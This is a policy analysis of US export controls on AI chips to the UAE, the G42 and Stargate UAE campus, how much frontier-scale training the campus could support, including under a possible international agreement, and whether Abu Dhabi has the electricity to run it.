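BIS does not define "U.S. company." The term could mean a company that is registered in the United States, has its headquarters there, or is mostly owned by American shareholders. Registration is cheap and shows little about who controls a company. According to Senate Banking Democrats, one of the two entities linked to Sheikh Tahnoun's purchase of World Liberty Financial shares was set up in Delaware. Moving G42's headquarters to the United States would make it fit the rule's description of the eight American companies. Selling a majority of its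 shares to Americans would change who ultimately controls G42, at least if the voting rights were sold with the shares.

Emirati officials have indicated that they have the last of these in mind. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that G42 plans to become an American company owned mainly by American investors, according to people familiar with the discussions. The talks about selling a majority stake, which Bloomberg reported in early September 2026, were only exploratory. Another option was to establish a new company in the United States, according to The Next Web. G42 declined to comment. No sale or restructuring had become public by early December, four months before the deadline.

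The Next Web argues that American ownership is attractive because it is the only arrangement G42 would not have to renew. It would also help with lenders, who will hesitate to finance several gigawatts of data centers on a nine-month permission. But American ownership would not guarantee permanent access. The note provides for automatic expiry and does not mention ownership, so BIS would still have to act even if G42 became American before the permission expired. BIS could also remove an American company from the list later.

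G42 can also seek to renew its permission by asking BIS for an advisory opinion, the procedure for any company that wants to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS has five more days to notify the applicant. If they met these deadlines, an application at the beginning of March would get an answer just in time. The Secretary does not have to consult the Defense and Energy departments, which normally take part in reviews of export licenses. A few political appointees could therefore quickly renew G42's permission or refuse to renew it.

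If the permission lapsed, G42 would need a license to receive more chips. It could keep the chips it already had, because the license requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within the country. G42 therefore has good reason to take as many deliveries as it can before April.

Whether G42 sells matters a great deal for training outside an agreement. If it remains an Emirati company, it can answer to Abu Dhabi alone but may lose its easy access to chips. With an American majority owner or headquarters, it would probably keep that access but come more fully under American law. If the United States then joined an agreement limiting training, Washington could order the company to comply, even in Abu Dhabi. The best outcome for Abu Dhabi would be a new American company that received the chips while Sheikh Tahnoun kept control through other contracts. BIS could accept such an arrangement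 because the rule leaves the term open.

### Why did Washington agree?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave mostly military and commercial reasons for easing export controls on the UAE. The UAE has been a Major Defense Partner of the United States since September 2024, and it supported Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It is also the largest American trading partner in the Middle East and, by BIS's figures, the source of more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the BIS press release for the rule, adds that the UAE has reaffirmed its promise of matching investments. Sheikh Tahnoun and other officials had approached the White House directly after the war began, according to Wall Street Journal reporting carried by The Jerusalem Post. They pointed to India, which gained trade benefits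 after becoming a major defense partner in 2016.

None of this shows that the chips will be safe in the UAE. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that being a great partner against Iran does not prove a country can keep a data center secure. BIS addresses the point only briefly. It praises the UAE's export controls and notes that BIS keeps an export control officer in the country to watch for illicit trade.

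Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, attacked this part of the case in a letter of August 5 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She wrote that past administrations reserved Country Group A for members of the international regimes through which states coordinate their export controls. The four regimes cover nuclear goods, missiles, chemical and biological materials, and conventional arms with related technology. The UAE belongs to none of them and has not tried to join. BIS's own table supports her on membership, since it marks the UAE under A:5 and leaves the columns for the four regimes blank. The comparison with India is also weaker because India had joined three of the four by the time it entered A:5 in 2018.

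Warren also cited a Politico report that the administration had overruled its career staff, who warned that the technology could reach China. The two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, asked which changes in the UAE's conduct had persuaded the Commerce Department that the danger was over. Their question is fair, because the published reasons are more about the UAE being a good ally than about the risk having fallen.

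The more politically charged objection concerns World Liberty Financial, the cryptocurrency company that President Trump and his sons launched in 2024 with the family of Steve Witkoff, later Trump's Middle East envoy. According to Senate Banking Democrats, Sheikh Tahnoun's side agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of the company four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Trump family companies reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and the Witkoffs at least $31 million. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel joined World Liberty's board. The Democrats' report lists ten decisions since then that benefited the UAE, including the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule, the May 2025 framework and that November's approval, and raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls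 on AI Chips* (Warren, 2026), issued on the day of the July rule, put Trump's own gain from the deal at $263 million.

The administration rejects the charge, as Helberg did in February. According to a reply printed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Trump's assets are in a trust that his children manage and there are no conflicts of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified in July that he had not discussed the restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty or the president's family. According to Kamlager-Dove and Meeks, he did not answer when asked whether Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had.

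Some of the ten decisions are poor evidence of a favor. Withdrawing the Diffusion Rule helped every country that faced a cap. In October 2025, nine months after the investment, G42 was still waiting for approval while American companies got theirs, and in November Humain received exactly as many chips as G42 did. The July 2026 rule fits the accusation better, since it gave the UAE better terms than it gave Saudi Arabia, reportedly against the advice of staff. But by then the UAE had also backed the American campaign against Iran, which could explain the rule too. The timing fits both explanations. Internal documents might show why the decision was made, and Warren, Kamlager-Dove and Meeks have asked for them.

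Democrats have also complained about the supply of chips at home. In a February 2026 statement on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they argued that American startups, universities and small businesses needed the chips that Trump wanted to send abroad. The promised matching investments in American data centers partly address this complaint, but they do not produce more chips in a year when Nvidia cannot meet demand.

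### How durable is the permission?

The UAE has little legal protection against losing its access to advanced chips. BIS issued its July rule without inviting public comment, as export control law allows, and could withdraw it the same way. For the most powerful chips, the regulations still contain a worldwide license requirement left over from the Diffusion Rule. BIS has chosen not to enforce that requirement against most countries since May 2025, and the July rule extends this policy to approved buyers in the UAE. A new administration could start enforcing the requirement without having to write a new system of controls.

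Congress will soon be less friendly to chip exports. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 54 seats in the Senate and about 255 in the House (Mesa 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). In January, Senator Elizabeth Warren is due to take over the Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. She plans for it to take up AI exports, and a majority can issue subpoenas (EconoTimes 2026, *Warren's Proposed Banking Agenda Targets Costs and Tech Oversight*). She already questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a hearing on December 3 (Curi 2026, *The Nvidia scandal is Elizabeth Warren's moment*).

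The Democrats cannot easily repeal the rule. Trump could veto a repeal, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, which is 13 more senators and about 35 more representatives than they have. Subpoenas are the more immediate threat. Warren will have three months between the start of the new Congress and G42's deadline. That is enough time to make a renewal embarrassing if the subpoenaed files show that staff objected or that the White House intervened.

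Even so, G42 will probably keep some form of access after April. The officials who wrote the rule will decide on its renewal, and the UAE has kept up its investments and its support in the war. OpenAI and its partners also have a stake in the outcome through Stargate UAE. Another temporary extension seems more likely than a permanent settlement, because a sale of G42 would be hard to finish in four months and each new deadline gives BIS bargaining power. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends replacing such separate deals with a consistent framework and formal oversight. Until that happens, the terms will depend heavily on who is in office, and Trump's term ends in January 2029, within the working life of chips that arrive today.

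The eight American companies have much firmer permission than G42. Their permission has no expiry date, and few politicians in either party object as strongly to Microsoft or Oracle owning chips abroad as to G42 owning them. But an American ban on training abroad would also bind these companies, so the UAE could not count on using their chips for forbidden training, even though these are most of the chips it can count on receiving.

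If Washington joined an agreement, BIS could also remove G42 and the government agencies from the list and halt shipments within days. The UAE would keep the chips already delivered, and the July rule does not require Washington to approve each of those deliveries.

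## Could the computing being built in the UAE train a frontier model?

The first stage of the campus is large enough to train a model on the scale of the 2025 frontier. Once full of chips, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could repeat the largest publicly known training run in a little over two months. The full gigawatt could do it in about eight days, but it will probably not be ready before 2028, when larger American sites should be running. Emirati developers have much less experience than training at this scale would require. Through early 2026, their largest training runs with published figures used about a hundredth as much computation as Grok 4.

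### What exists and what is planned

The UAE-US AI Campus was unveiled in May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build five gigawatts of data centers there, on ten square miles of Abu Dhabi, and operate them with American companies. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, whose first phase is 200 megawatts in two buildings.

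Only those two buildings are clearly under construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, which tracks the site through satellite images and company statements, dates the start of land clearing to June 2025. By November 2025 both buildings were partly complete, and there was no clear sign of others. On November 23, 2026, Epoch AI's entry still listed current capacity as zero but projected that both buildings would be running by December 1.

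That projection is less certain than its exact date suggests. Epoch AI based it on a comparison with a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate. In November 2025 the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the one in Ajman but were being built faster, so Epoch AI expected both sites to be ready in December 2026. The Ajman building was more than a year late, and the newest satellite image of the Abu Dhabi site dates from before the Iran war.

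G42's schedule has slipped too. The first 200 megawatts were once due in the third quarter of 2026, according to UAE Preferred. In late October, G42 still said only that they would start operating in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. By early December, no one had publicly confirmed that any of the machines were running.

The buildings also need chips. About 100,000 GB300s would use 200 megawatts, and the approval G42 received in November 2025 covered only 35,000. G42 and Oracle can now import more without a license, but the number delivered is not public. The site could therefore open with much of its space empty.

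Epoch AI's median estimate for when Stargate UAE will add its other 800 megawatts is January 2028. In its optimistic case, work on eight more buildings starts simultaneously in December 2025 and the site reaches a gigawatt by the third quarter of 2027, but Epoch considers a staggered start more realistic. It estimates that the gigawatt will cost $37.9 billion, about a quarter more than the $30 billion given in most press reports.

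The remaining four gigawatts are only planned. Emirati authorities will probably now spread them over several sites because of the Iranian attacks, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. This would make a single very large run harder. Chips in different places can train one model together, but they need fast fiber links and training methods that tolerate delay. Epoch AI expects that developers may spread runs over more clusters anyway to keep growing.

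Outside the campus, Microsoft's computing is the best documented. Its chips and licenses as of late 2025 add up to roughly 26,000 H100s, about a tenth of what the first phase of Stargate UAE should hold. According to a press release on Zawya, Microsoft and G42 have announced another 200 megawatts of data center capacity, which Khazna will deliver. The first of it should come online before the end of 2026.

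The chips that Microsoft is known to have licenses for would fill little of that space. The newer licenses cover the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, or about 7,500 GB300s, which would draw around 15 megawatts. The rest of the space must be for ordinary cloud services or chips that Microsoft has been able to import without a license since July. *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf* (Warner, 2026) reports that the company will spend at least $10 billion in the region by 2030, on data centers and backup cables. At Epoch AI's price for Stargate UAE, $10 billion would buy about a quarter of a gigawatt even if Microsoft spent all of it on AI data centers in the UAE.

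Other companies' plans are harder to convert into computing power. Oracle is opening more data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia but is wary of revealing where (Nagraj, *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2026). Centix Global AI, an Emirati firm, has signed a framework agreement for a 200-megawatt campus in Al-Ain, an inland city in the emirate of Abu Dhabi (MEED, *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain*, 2026).

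### How much training could the chips do?

Four numbers determine how much computation a cluster can put into a training run:

training compute = chips × operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, and broken parts interrupt the work. Meta reported around 40 percent for its Llama 3.1 model in 2024, so 35 percent is a slightly cautious assumption. A 90-day run lasts 7,776,000 seconds.

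The speed of a GB300 is easy to get wrong. Nvidia advertises 5×10^15 operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic, in which each number takes up 16 bits of memory. But that figure assumes that the chip can skip many calculations that involve zeros, which developers rarely arrange for in training. Without this shortcut, the speed is 2.5×10^15. For the 35,000 chips in G42's first approval, the formula gives:

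35,000 × 2.5×10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.4×10^26 operations

This is about half the compute used to train Grok 4. It is more than Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 1.5×10^26 for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model in the spring of 2025.

Two details could each double the result. Chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely that way. In 8-bit arithmetic, the same 35,000 chips would reach 4.8×10^26 operations, almost exactly the figure for Grok 4. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module that contains two of these chips. The Commerce Department's approval seems to refer to single chips, but if it covers modules, G42 could have bought twice as much computing.

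The same method works for whole sites. Epoch AI converts the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE into 253,000 H100-equivalents, which matches 100,000 GB300s at the speed used here. The chips' power draw supports that number. *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a press release in IT Business Net, cites an estimate by the market research company TrendForce that a rack of 72 GB300s draws about 140 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips would need about 196 megawatts before cooling.

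| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Operations in 90 days, 16-bit | Multiple of Grok 4, 16-bit to 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chips and licenses in the UAE, late 2025 | 26,000 | 7×10^25 | 0.14 to 0.28 |
| G42's first approval, 35,000 GB300s | 88,000 | 2.4×10^26 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 megawatts | 253,000 | 6.8×10^26 | 1.4 to 2.7 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis, in 2026 | 1,500,000 | 4.0×10^27 | 8 to 16 |
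| Stargate UAE, 1 gigawatt, projected for January 2028 | 2,021,000 | 5.4×10^27 | 11 to 22 |
| Meta's Hyperion, projected for January 2028 | 3,700,000 | 1.0×10^28 | 20 to 40 |

The figures assume 35 percent utilization and a single network connecting all the chips, which Microsoft's scattered chips do not have. Scher and colleagues' example of 16 H100s implies a higher rate, about 10^15 operations per second per chip. That is roughly half the chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic and three times the rate used for the 16-bit column. At that rate, the first 200 megawatts could repeat Grok 4's training in a little over three weeks instead of 66 days.

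The full gigawatt has eight times the computing power of the first phase but only five times the electrical capacity. Epoch AI evidently expects the later buildings to use newer chips, which do more work per watt. If G42 had to fill those buildings with GB300s, a 90-day run would reach about 3.4×10^27 operations, nearly 40 percent less than with the newer chips.

A developer needs chips for experiments as well as for the final training run. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but probably used more on GPT-5 once experiments were included. It put OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development at about $9 billion in 2025, up from $5 billion a year earlier. An American company can run experiments at home and use Abu Dhabi for the final run. A developer working outside an agreement might have no other large site, and would then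 have to divide the same chips between experiments and the final run.

### How fast is the frontier moving?

The computation used in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year, doubling about every five months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If the record grew at that rate after Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would reach about 5×10^27 operations by December 2026 and almost 3×10^28 by January 2028.

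No published estimate confirms a run that large, but the leading companies reveal little about their training, so the real record is probably higher than Grok 4's. The hardware for a bigger run exists. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, had 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment in September 2026. With computing power equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips, the site could perform 4×10^27 operations in 90 days.

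The first phase of Stargate UAE has about a sixth of that computing power. It would need 21 months to reach 5×10^27 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or nearly 11 months in 8-bit. Both exceed Epoch AI's nine-month limit for an economical run. The first phase is therefore probably too small to match the frontier at the end of 2026, though it could have set the record in 2025.

The complete one-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster would have about a third more computing power than Colossus 2 has now. But Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have nearly twice as much as Stargate UAE by January 2028. To keep up with the trend then, a developer in Abu Dhabi would have to train in 8-bit arithmetic on the whole cluster for most of nine months, leaving no computing power for experiments or customers.

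Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, uses another measure: how many models the size of GPT-4 a site could train in a month. The largest data center in December 2025 could train more than 20, and Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to train over 225 by the end of 2027. By that measure, Stargate UAE could train about 11 with its first phase and about 85 when complete.

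The computing power used in training runs may not keep growing fivefold a year. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so training runs can sustain their pace only if they use an ever larger share of the chips or last longer. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI, which says that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Slower growth would help latecomers like the UAE catch up.

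An agreement could slow it much more. If the parties stopped at the end of 2026, when their largest training run had used 5×10^27 operations, the gigawatt of computing in Abu Dhabi, once finished, could match that run in about 12 weeks. Training for longer would exceed anything the parties had allowed themselves.

The campus matters less under a lower compute ceiling, because smaller sites could exceed it too. The campus's first phase could pass even Belfield's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 13 days. Runs of that size are no longer unusual. Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10^26 operations, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

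If the campus reached five gigawatts with the same mix of chips as the finished Stargate UAE, it would have the computing power of about ten million H100s. It could perform about 8×10^28 operations in nine months, close to the run of 10^29 that Belfield thought possible by 2030. G42 has not started building this version of the campus, the only one that would clearly compete with the largest American sites.

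### Is the campus meant for training or inference?

Officials have mostly described using the computing for inference, which means running models that have already been trained. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the campus as a regional platform from which American cloud companies could offer "latency-friendly" services to the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 2,000 miles of the UAE. Latency, the delay between a request and the answer, matters to someone waiting for a chatbot but not to a training run, which has no users.

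The companies have also promoted the project as a way to provide access to finished models. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said that Stargate UAE would be able to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants the UAE to export AI services and has said that its infrastructure could reach about four billion people, though EconoTimes notes that he did not list overseas customers or forecast revenue.

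Training is not excluded, though. Gulf News' *Microsoft ramps up $15.2b UAE investment to supercharge AI growth* lists "large-scale model training" among the uses of Microsoft's planned systems in the UAE. The Commerce Department's announcement reserves the campus for American cloud companies and approved providers but does not restrict what they may use the machines for. OpenAI, the main user of Stargate UAE, trains frontier models and could do some of that work in Abu Dhabi.

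The chips could train a frontier model if the network connecting them were fast enough. Each rack of GB300s already joins 72 of them with very fast links, but the design of the network between racks at Stargate UAE is not public. If G42 built a slower network to save money, it could replace that network later. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* puts the network at 9 to 13 percent of the cost of developing a model. A tenth of the $7.6 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the first 200 megawatts would be less than $1 billion, which Abu Dhabi could easily pay. Getting the switches and cables might be harder than paying for them if the suppliers' governments objected.

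Newer training methods also make the distinction less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is a form of inference. Small groups of chips can work on separate problems and send back only their results, so they need to communicate less than chips training a model on text. A data center with a modest network could therefore do a large part of this work, even if it could not run the earlier stages of training efficiently.

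The stated purpose is a fair guide to how OpenAI and its partners will use the campus while they can train elsewhere. It would be much less reliable under an agreement, because a site outside the treaty might then be more valuable for training than for answering questions.

### What have Emirati developers trained?

Three organizations in Abu Dhabi have built most of the country's large language models. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research center, makes the Falcon models. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) leads the K2 series and has worked with G42 and the American chip company Cerebras on the Arabic-focused Jais models.

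Developers do not always publish how much computation they used to train a model, but it can be estimated from the model's size and the amount of training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an individual weight in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word). Two of these are used to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. TII trained Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters, on 3.5 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion, or 3.8×10^24, operations.

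| Model | Release | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 13B | August 2023 | 13 billion | 395 billion | 3×10^22 | 1/16,000 |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8×10^24 | 1/130 |
| K2-65B | May 2024 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5×10^23 | 1/900 |
| Falcon-H1 34B | May 2025 | 34 billion | 18 trillion | 3.7×10^24 | 1/140 |
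| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5.0×10^24 | 1/100 |

The UAE came closest to the frontier with Falcon 180B. When it was released, it was the largest model with publicly downloadable weights, and training it had taken roughly a fifth as much computation as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Over the next two years, the computation used in the largest Emirati training runs grew by only about a third, while computation at the frontier grew more than tenfold. K2-V2, released almost three years after GPT-4, took about a quarter as much computation.

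Lack of computation explains only part of the gap. DeepSeek-V3 was near the state of the art at the start of 2025, yet its final training run used less computation than TII's Falcon 180B or MBZUAI's K2-V2. DeepSeek got more from each operation through a more efficient design, better data and more effective training methods. MBZUAI has made progress on this. It reports that K2-V2 beats Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba, and approaches Alibaba's larger Qwen3-235B from the spring of 2025. That would place K2-V2 behind the best open models available at its release, and further behind the closed American ones.

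Some Emirati models started from foreign ones. In September 2025, MBZUAI and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They built it on Qwen2.5-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba, which had already done by far the most expensive part of the training. Several Jais models from 2024 were adaptations of Meta's Llama 2. Since then, the developers have relied less on foreign models. They trained Jais 2, with 70 billion parameters, from scratch, and MBZUAI based the second version of K2 Think on its own K2-V2.

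Much of the hardware was foreign as well. TII trained Falcon 180B on Amazon's cloud, using up to 4,096 A100s, and G42 and its partners trained the first Jais model on a Cerebras supercomputer in California. The UAE's record of developing models therefore doesn't show that it has hosted large training runs.

The first phase of Stargate UAE would give local developers far more computing power than they have ever used. At the utilization assumed above, 100,000 GB300s could perform all the operations in K2-V2's initial training in about 16 hours. But a run a hundred times larger would bring new problems. With tens of thousands of chips, some part fails every few hours, and the developer must catch errors that could spoil weeks of work. The team also needs far more good data, and enough experience with medium-sized runs to know which design will still work at full scale. OpenAI, Anthropic and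 Google learned to handle these problems over several generations of models, and Emirati developers have skipped most of those steps.

Emirati labs could hire people who have trained frontier models. MBZUAI has a laboratory in Silicon Valley as well as those in Abu Dhabi and Paris, which helps it recruit researchers who do not want to move to the Gulf. Under an agreement that included the United States and France, staff in Silicon Valley and Paris would probably have to relocate or stop working on prohibited training runs.

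A quicker route would be for MBZUAI and G42 to repeat what they did with K2 Think, using much more computing power. They could take the strongest open model available, from China or elsewhere, and continue its training in Abu Dhabi. They would then skip initial pretraining, the stage in which they have the least experience at scale. The result would probably not be the best model in the world while others were still advancing, but it could be dangerous under a treaty as strict as the one Scher and colleagues propose, which would limit further training of existing models to 10^23 operations. The first phase of Stargate UAE could perform that many operations in about 20 minutes.

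## Does the UAE have the electricity?

Abu Dhabi can probably power the first 200 megawatts of the campus from plants it already has. By January 2028, when Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to reach a gigawatt, two new sources of a gigawatt each should be running, though supply could still be tight on hot summer nights. Powering the full five gigawatts would require more new plants than the emirate has under construction or out to tender.

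### The power system today

Gigawatts measure how fast a site uses electricity, and terawatt-hours (TWh) measure how much it uses over time. A site that draws one gigawatt continuously for a year uses 8.76 TWh. The UAE generated 192.7 TWh in 2025 and consumed 174.5 TWh, according to energy ministry figures in Aletihad's *UAE renewable energy capacity grows more than 63-fold in 10 years* (2026). Its installed capacity, the most its power plants could produce at once, was about 52 gigawatts at the end of 2025, based on Reddy's (2026) report that 7.91 gigawatts of renewables made up 15.3 percent of the total.

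Abu Dhabi has 25 gigawatts of capacity, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's power demand to double by 2050 amid rapid economic expansion* (2026). The Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC), a state company, buys all of the emirate's power and supplies some of its neighbors. Demand on its system peaked at 16.4 gigawatts in 2022, and EWEC expected the peak to reach 24.3 gigawatts by 2030, according to MEES (2023), an energy newsletter. Steady growth between those two figures would put the 2026 peak at about 20 gigawatts.

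The apparent surplus of five gigawatts is smaller at night, because roughly four gigawatts of Abu Dhabi's capacity is solar and air conditioners run all night in August. Without solar, about 21 gigawatts of capacity remain. Demand is somewhat lower on a hot night than in the afternoon, but EWEC must also keep a reserve in case a large unit fails, such as one of the 1.4-gigawatt reactors at the Barakah nuclear plant.

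The country as a whole has more room. MEES (2025) judged that the UAE had more than enough capacity to meet its demand. Dubai's demand peaked at 11.4 gigawatts in 2025, and the *Annual Statistics Booklet 2025* from DEWA, the city's utility, shows 14.1 gigawatts of capacity without solar. The UAE also has much more to spare in winter. Its average output over the year is 22 gigawatts, while the peaks of Dubai and EWEC's system alone add up to about 31. A training run of seven or eight months could start in October and avoid the worst of the summer.

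Gas produced 71 percent of the UAE's electricity in 2024, nuclear power 23 percent and renewables 5 percent, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026). Nearly all the nuclear and gas plants can run day and night, which suits a data center. Barakah's four reactors generate about 40 TWh a year, according to the World Nuclear Association's *United Arab Emirates* (2026), but existing customers use that output. If the campus took it, gas plants would have to make up the difference. A developer in Abu Dhabi can still claim to run on nuclear power by buying certificates. Hundt, Feldman and colleagues distinguish these from any right to buy electricity directly from a plant in *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026).

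### How much would the campus use?

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and removing that heat takes more electricity. Power usage effectiveness is the total power a site draws divided by the power that reaches its computers. IT Business Net gives 1.18 as the usual design figure for new data centers in the UAE, so a gigawatt of computing would draw 1.18 gigawatts from the grid.

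| Stage | Load with cooling | Electricity per year | Share of UAE consumption in 2025 | Share of Abu Dhabi's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 megawatts | 0.24 GW | 2.1 TWh | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Stargate UAE, 1 gigawatt | 1.18 GW | 10.3 TWh | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| Full campus, 5 gigawatts | 5.9 GW | 51.7 TWh | 30% | 24% |

These figures assume every chip runs at full power all year, which no operator achieves. But the overhead factor of 1.18 is a design figure for the whole site, and cooling uses the most power on July and August afternoons, when the grid is also under the most strain. If the overhead rose to 30 percent on those afternoons, the full campus would draw 6.5 gigawatts.

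Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the full campus would use about a quarter of current electricity demand. That matches the 43.8 TWh that five gigawatts would use running all year, provided that cooling needs no extra power or is already included in the five gigawatts announced in 2025. Even without extra power for cooling, the campus would use more electricity than Barakah generates.

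### Did the utility plan for it?

EWEC made its forecast of 24.3 gigawatts almost two years before the two governments announced the campus. It published another long-term plan in February 2024, according to MEED's *Abu Dhabi to quit gas-fired generation by 2050* (2024), but that was still 15 months before the announcement. Neither could have included the campus as such. In the earlier forecast, total demand grew by 7.9 gigawatts in eight years, and the campus alone would add three-quarters as much.

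In a newer forecast, from March 2026, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that all data centers in the UAE used about 3 TWh of electricity in 2025 and would use just over 6 TWh in 2030, as Hundt and colleagues report. The increase would cover little more than the first 200 megawatts of the Stargate UAE campus. The full campus would need 10.3 TWh a year, so Wood Mackenzie must have assumed that most of it would be built after 2030 or sit unused. Hundt and colleagues note that faster growth could require more gas turbines.

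Abdulaziz Alobaidli, an official at Abu Dhabi's Department of Energy, did include AI when he told The National in August 2026 that electricity demand would double by 2050. He expects capacity to rise from 25 to 50 gigawatts by then. That would add about one gigawatt a year for all uses, and the full campus would need nearly six years of that growth.

### The two new sources

Abu Dhabi is building two power sources with AI data centers in mind. One is a 1 GW gas plant at Al Dhafra. In April 2025, a month before the campus was announced, EWEC agreed to buy the plant's output for 24 years. TAQA, the state-controlled utility that owns the plant, has started construction, according to Zawya's *TAQA and EWEC announce financial closing for the 1 GW Al Dhafra*. The plant costs about AED 3.6 billion, or just under $1 billion.

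The other combines solar panels and batteries to deliver one gigawatt around the clock. Masdar, Abu Dhabi's renewable energy company, is building it with EWEC for $6 billion and expects to start it up in 2027. It will have 5.2 gigawatts of panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of storage, according to Khaleej Times' *Taqa records total net income of Dh7.5 billion for 2025*. In strong sunlight, the panels can produce about five times the one gigawatt needed, and the surplus charges the batteries. Full batteries could supply a gigawatt for 19 hours, longer than any night. Several days of dust or cloud could leave the project short of power, so the rest of the grid has to back it up.

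Solar power with batteries costs six times as much to build as the gas plant but needs no fuel. Both cost far less than the computers, and even the solar project would add only 16 percent to Epoch AI's estimate of what Stargate UAE will cost.

### Why builders call the power abundant

Abu Dhabi has little idle capacity on a summer night, but the state can quickly add more. EWEC forecasts demand, decides which plants to build and buys their output. TAQA has exclusive rights to the emirate's transmission and distribution networks and at least 40 percent of its conventional power projects, according to its *Integrated Report 2025*. A few officials can therefore approve a data center, its power plant and the line between them as one project. The desert site is large and nearly empty, and no elected local council can refuse a permit.

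Power is also cheap. Oxford Economics' *Why Gulf cities are strongly positioned to scale* puts the industrial price in Abu Dhabi at about 5 to 7 cents per kilowatt-hour and attributes the low price to subsidies and large solar farms. At that price, Stargate UAE's electricity would cost $520 million to $720 million a year, less than 2 percent of the site's construction cost.

American developers often wait longer for a grid connection than developers in the UAE. In 2024, Dominion Energy, which serves the world's largest cluster of data centers in Northern Virginia, warned that new large sites could wait up to seven years. Local opposition has also grown over electricity bills, noise and water. By early 2025, Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition, had counted $64 billion of American projects blocked or delayed. Epoch AI's dates for the Abu Dhabi site imply 18 months from the first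 land clearing to 200 megawatts and 31 months to the full gigawatt.

The fastest American builders are at least that fast. Some have avoided the wait by installing their own gas turbines, as Elon Musk's xAI did in Memphis. Abu Dhabi's advantage is mainly that a project with the rulers' support is unlikely to get stuck. This advantage would matter more under an international agreement, because a developer might have no American site to fall back on.

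### Turbines, gas and water

Orders for large gas turbines have piled up around the world. By the end of 2025, GE Vernova, one of the biggest makers, had sold nearly all its production through 2028. The war added to the backlog by damaging Qatar's gas export plants. Three manufacturers supply the large turbines those plants need, and repairs could take up to five years, according to JPT's *$25 Billion in Middle East War Damage to Disrupt Energy Supply Chains* (2026). Al Dhafra is already under construction, so TAQA has probably secured its turbines, but a plant that EWEC ordered today might not run before the end of the decade.

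The UAE is rich in oil but imports some of its gas. According to the EIA, it produced 2.2 quadrillion British thermal units of gas in 2024 and used 2.7, so imports met nearly a fifth of its needs. Much of the imported gas comes from Qatar through the Dolphin pipeline. Running the full campus on gas alone would raise the country's gas use by 12 to 16 percent, depending on the power plants' efficiency. The UAE could supply that much by diverting domestic gas it plans to export. It plans to open an export terminal for liquefied gas at Ruwais in 2028, and the campus would need two-thirds to nine-tenths of the gas the terminal can handle. But the state would have to give up the export income and perhaps break contracts with foreign buyers.

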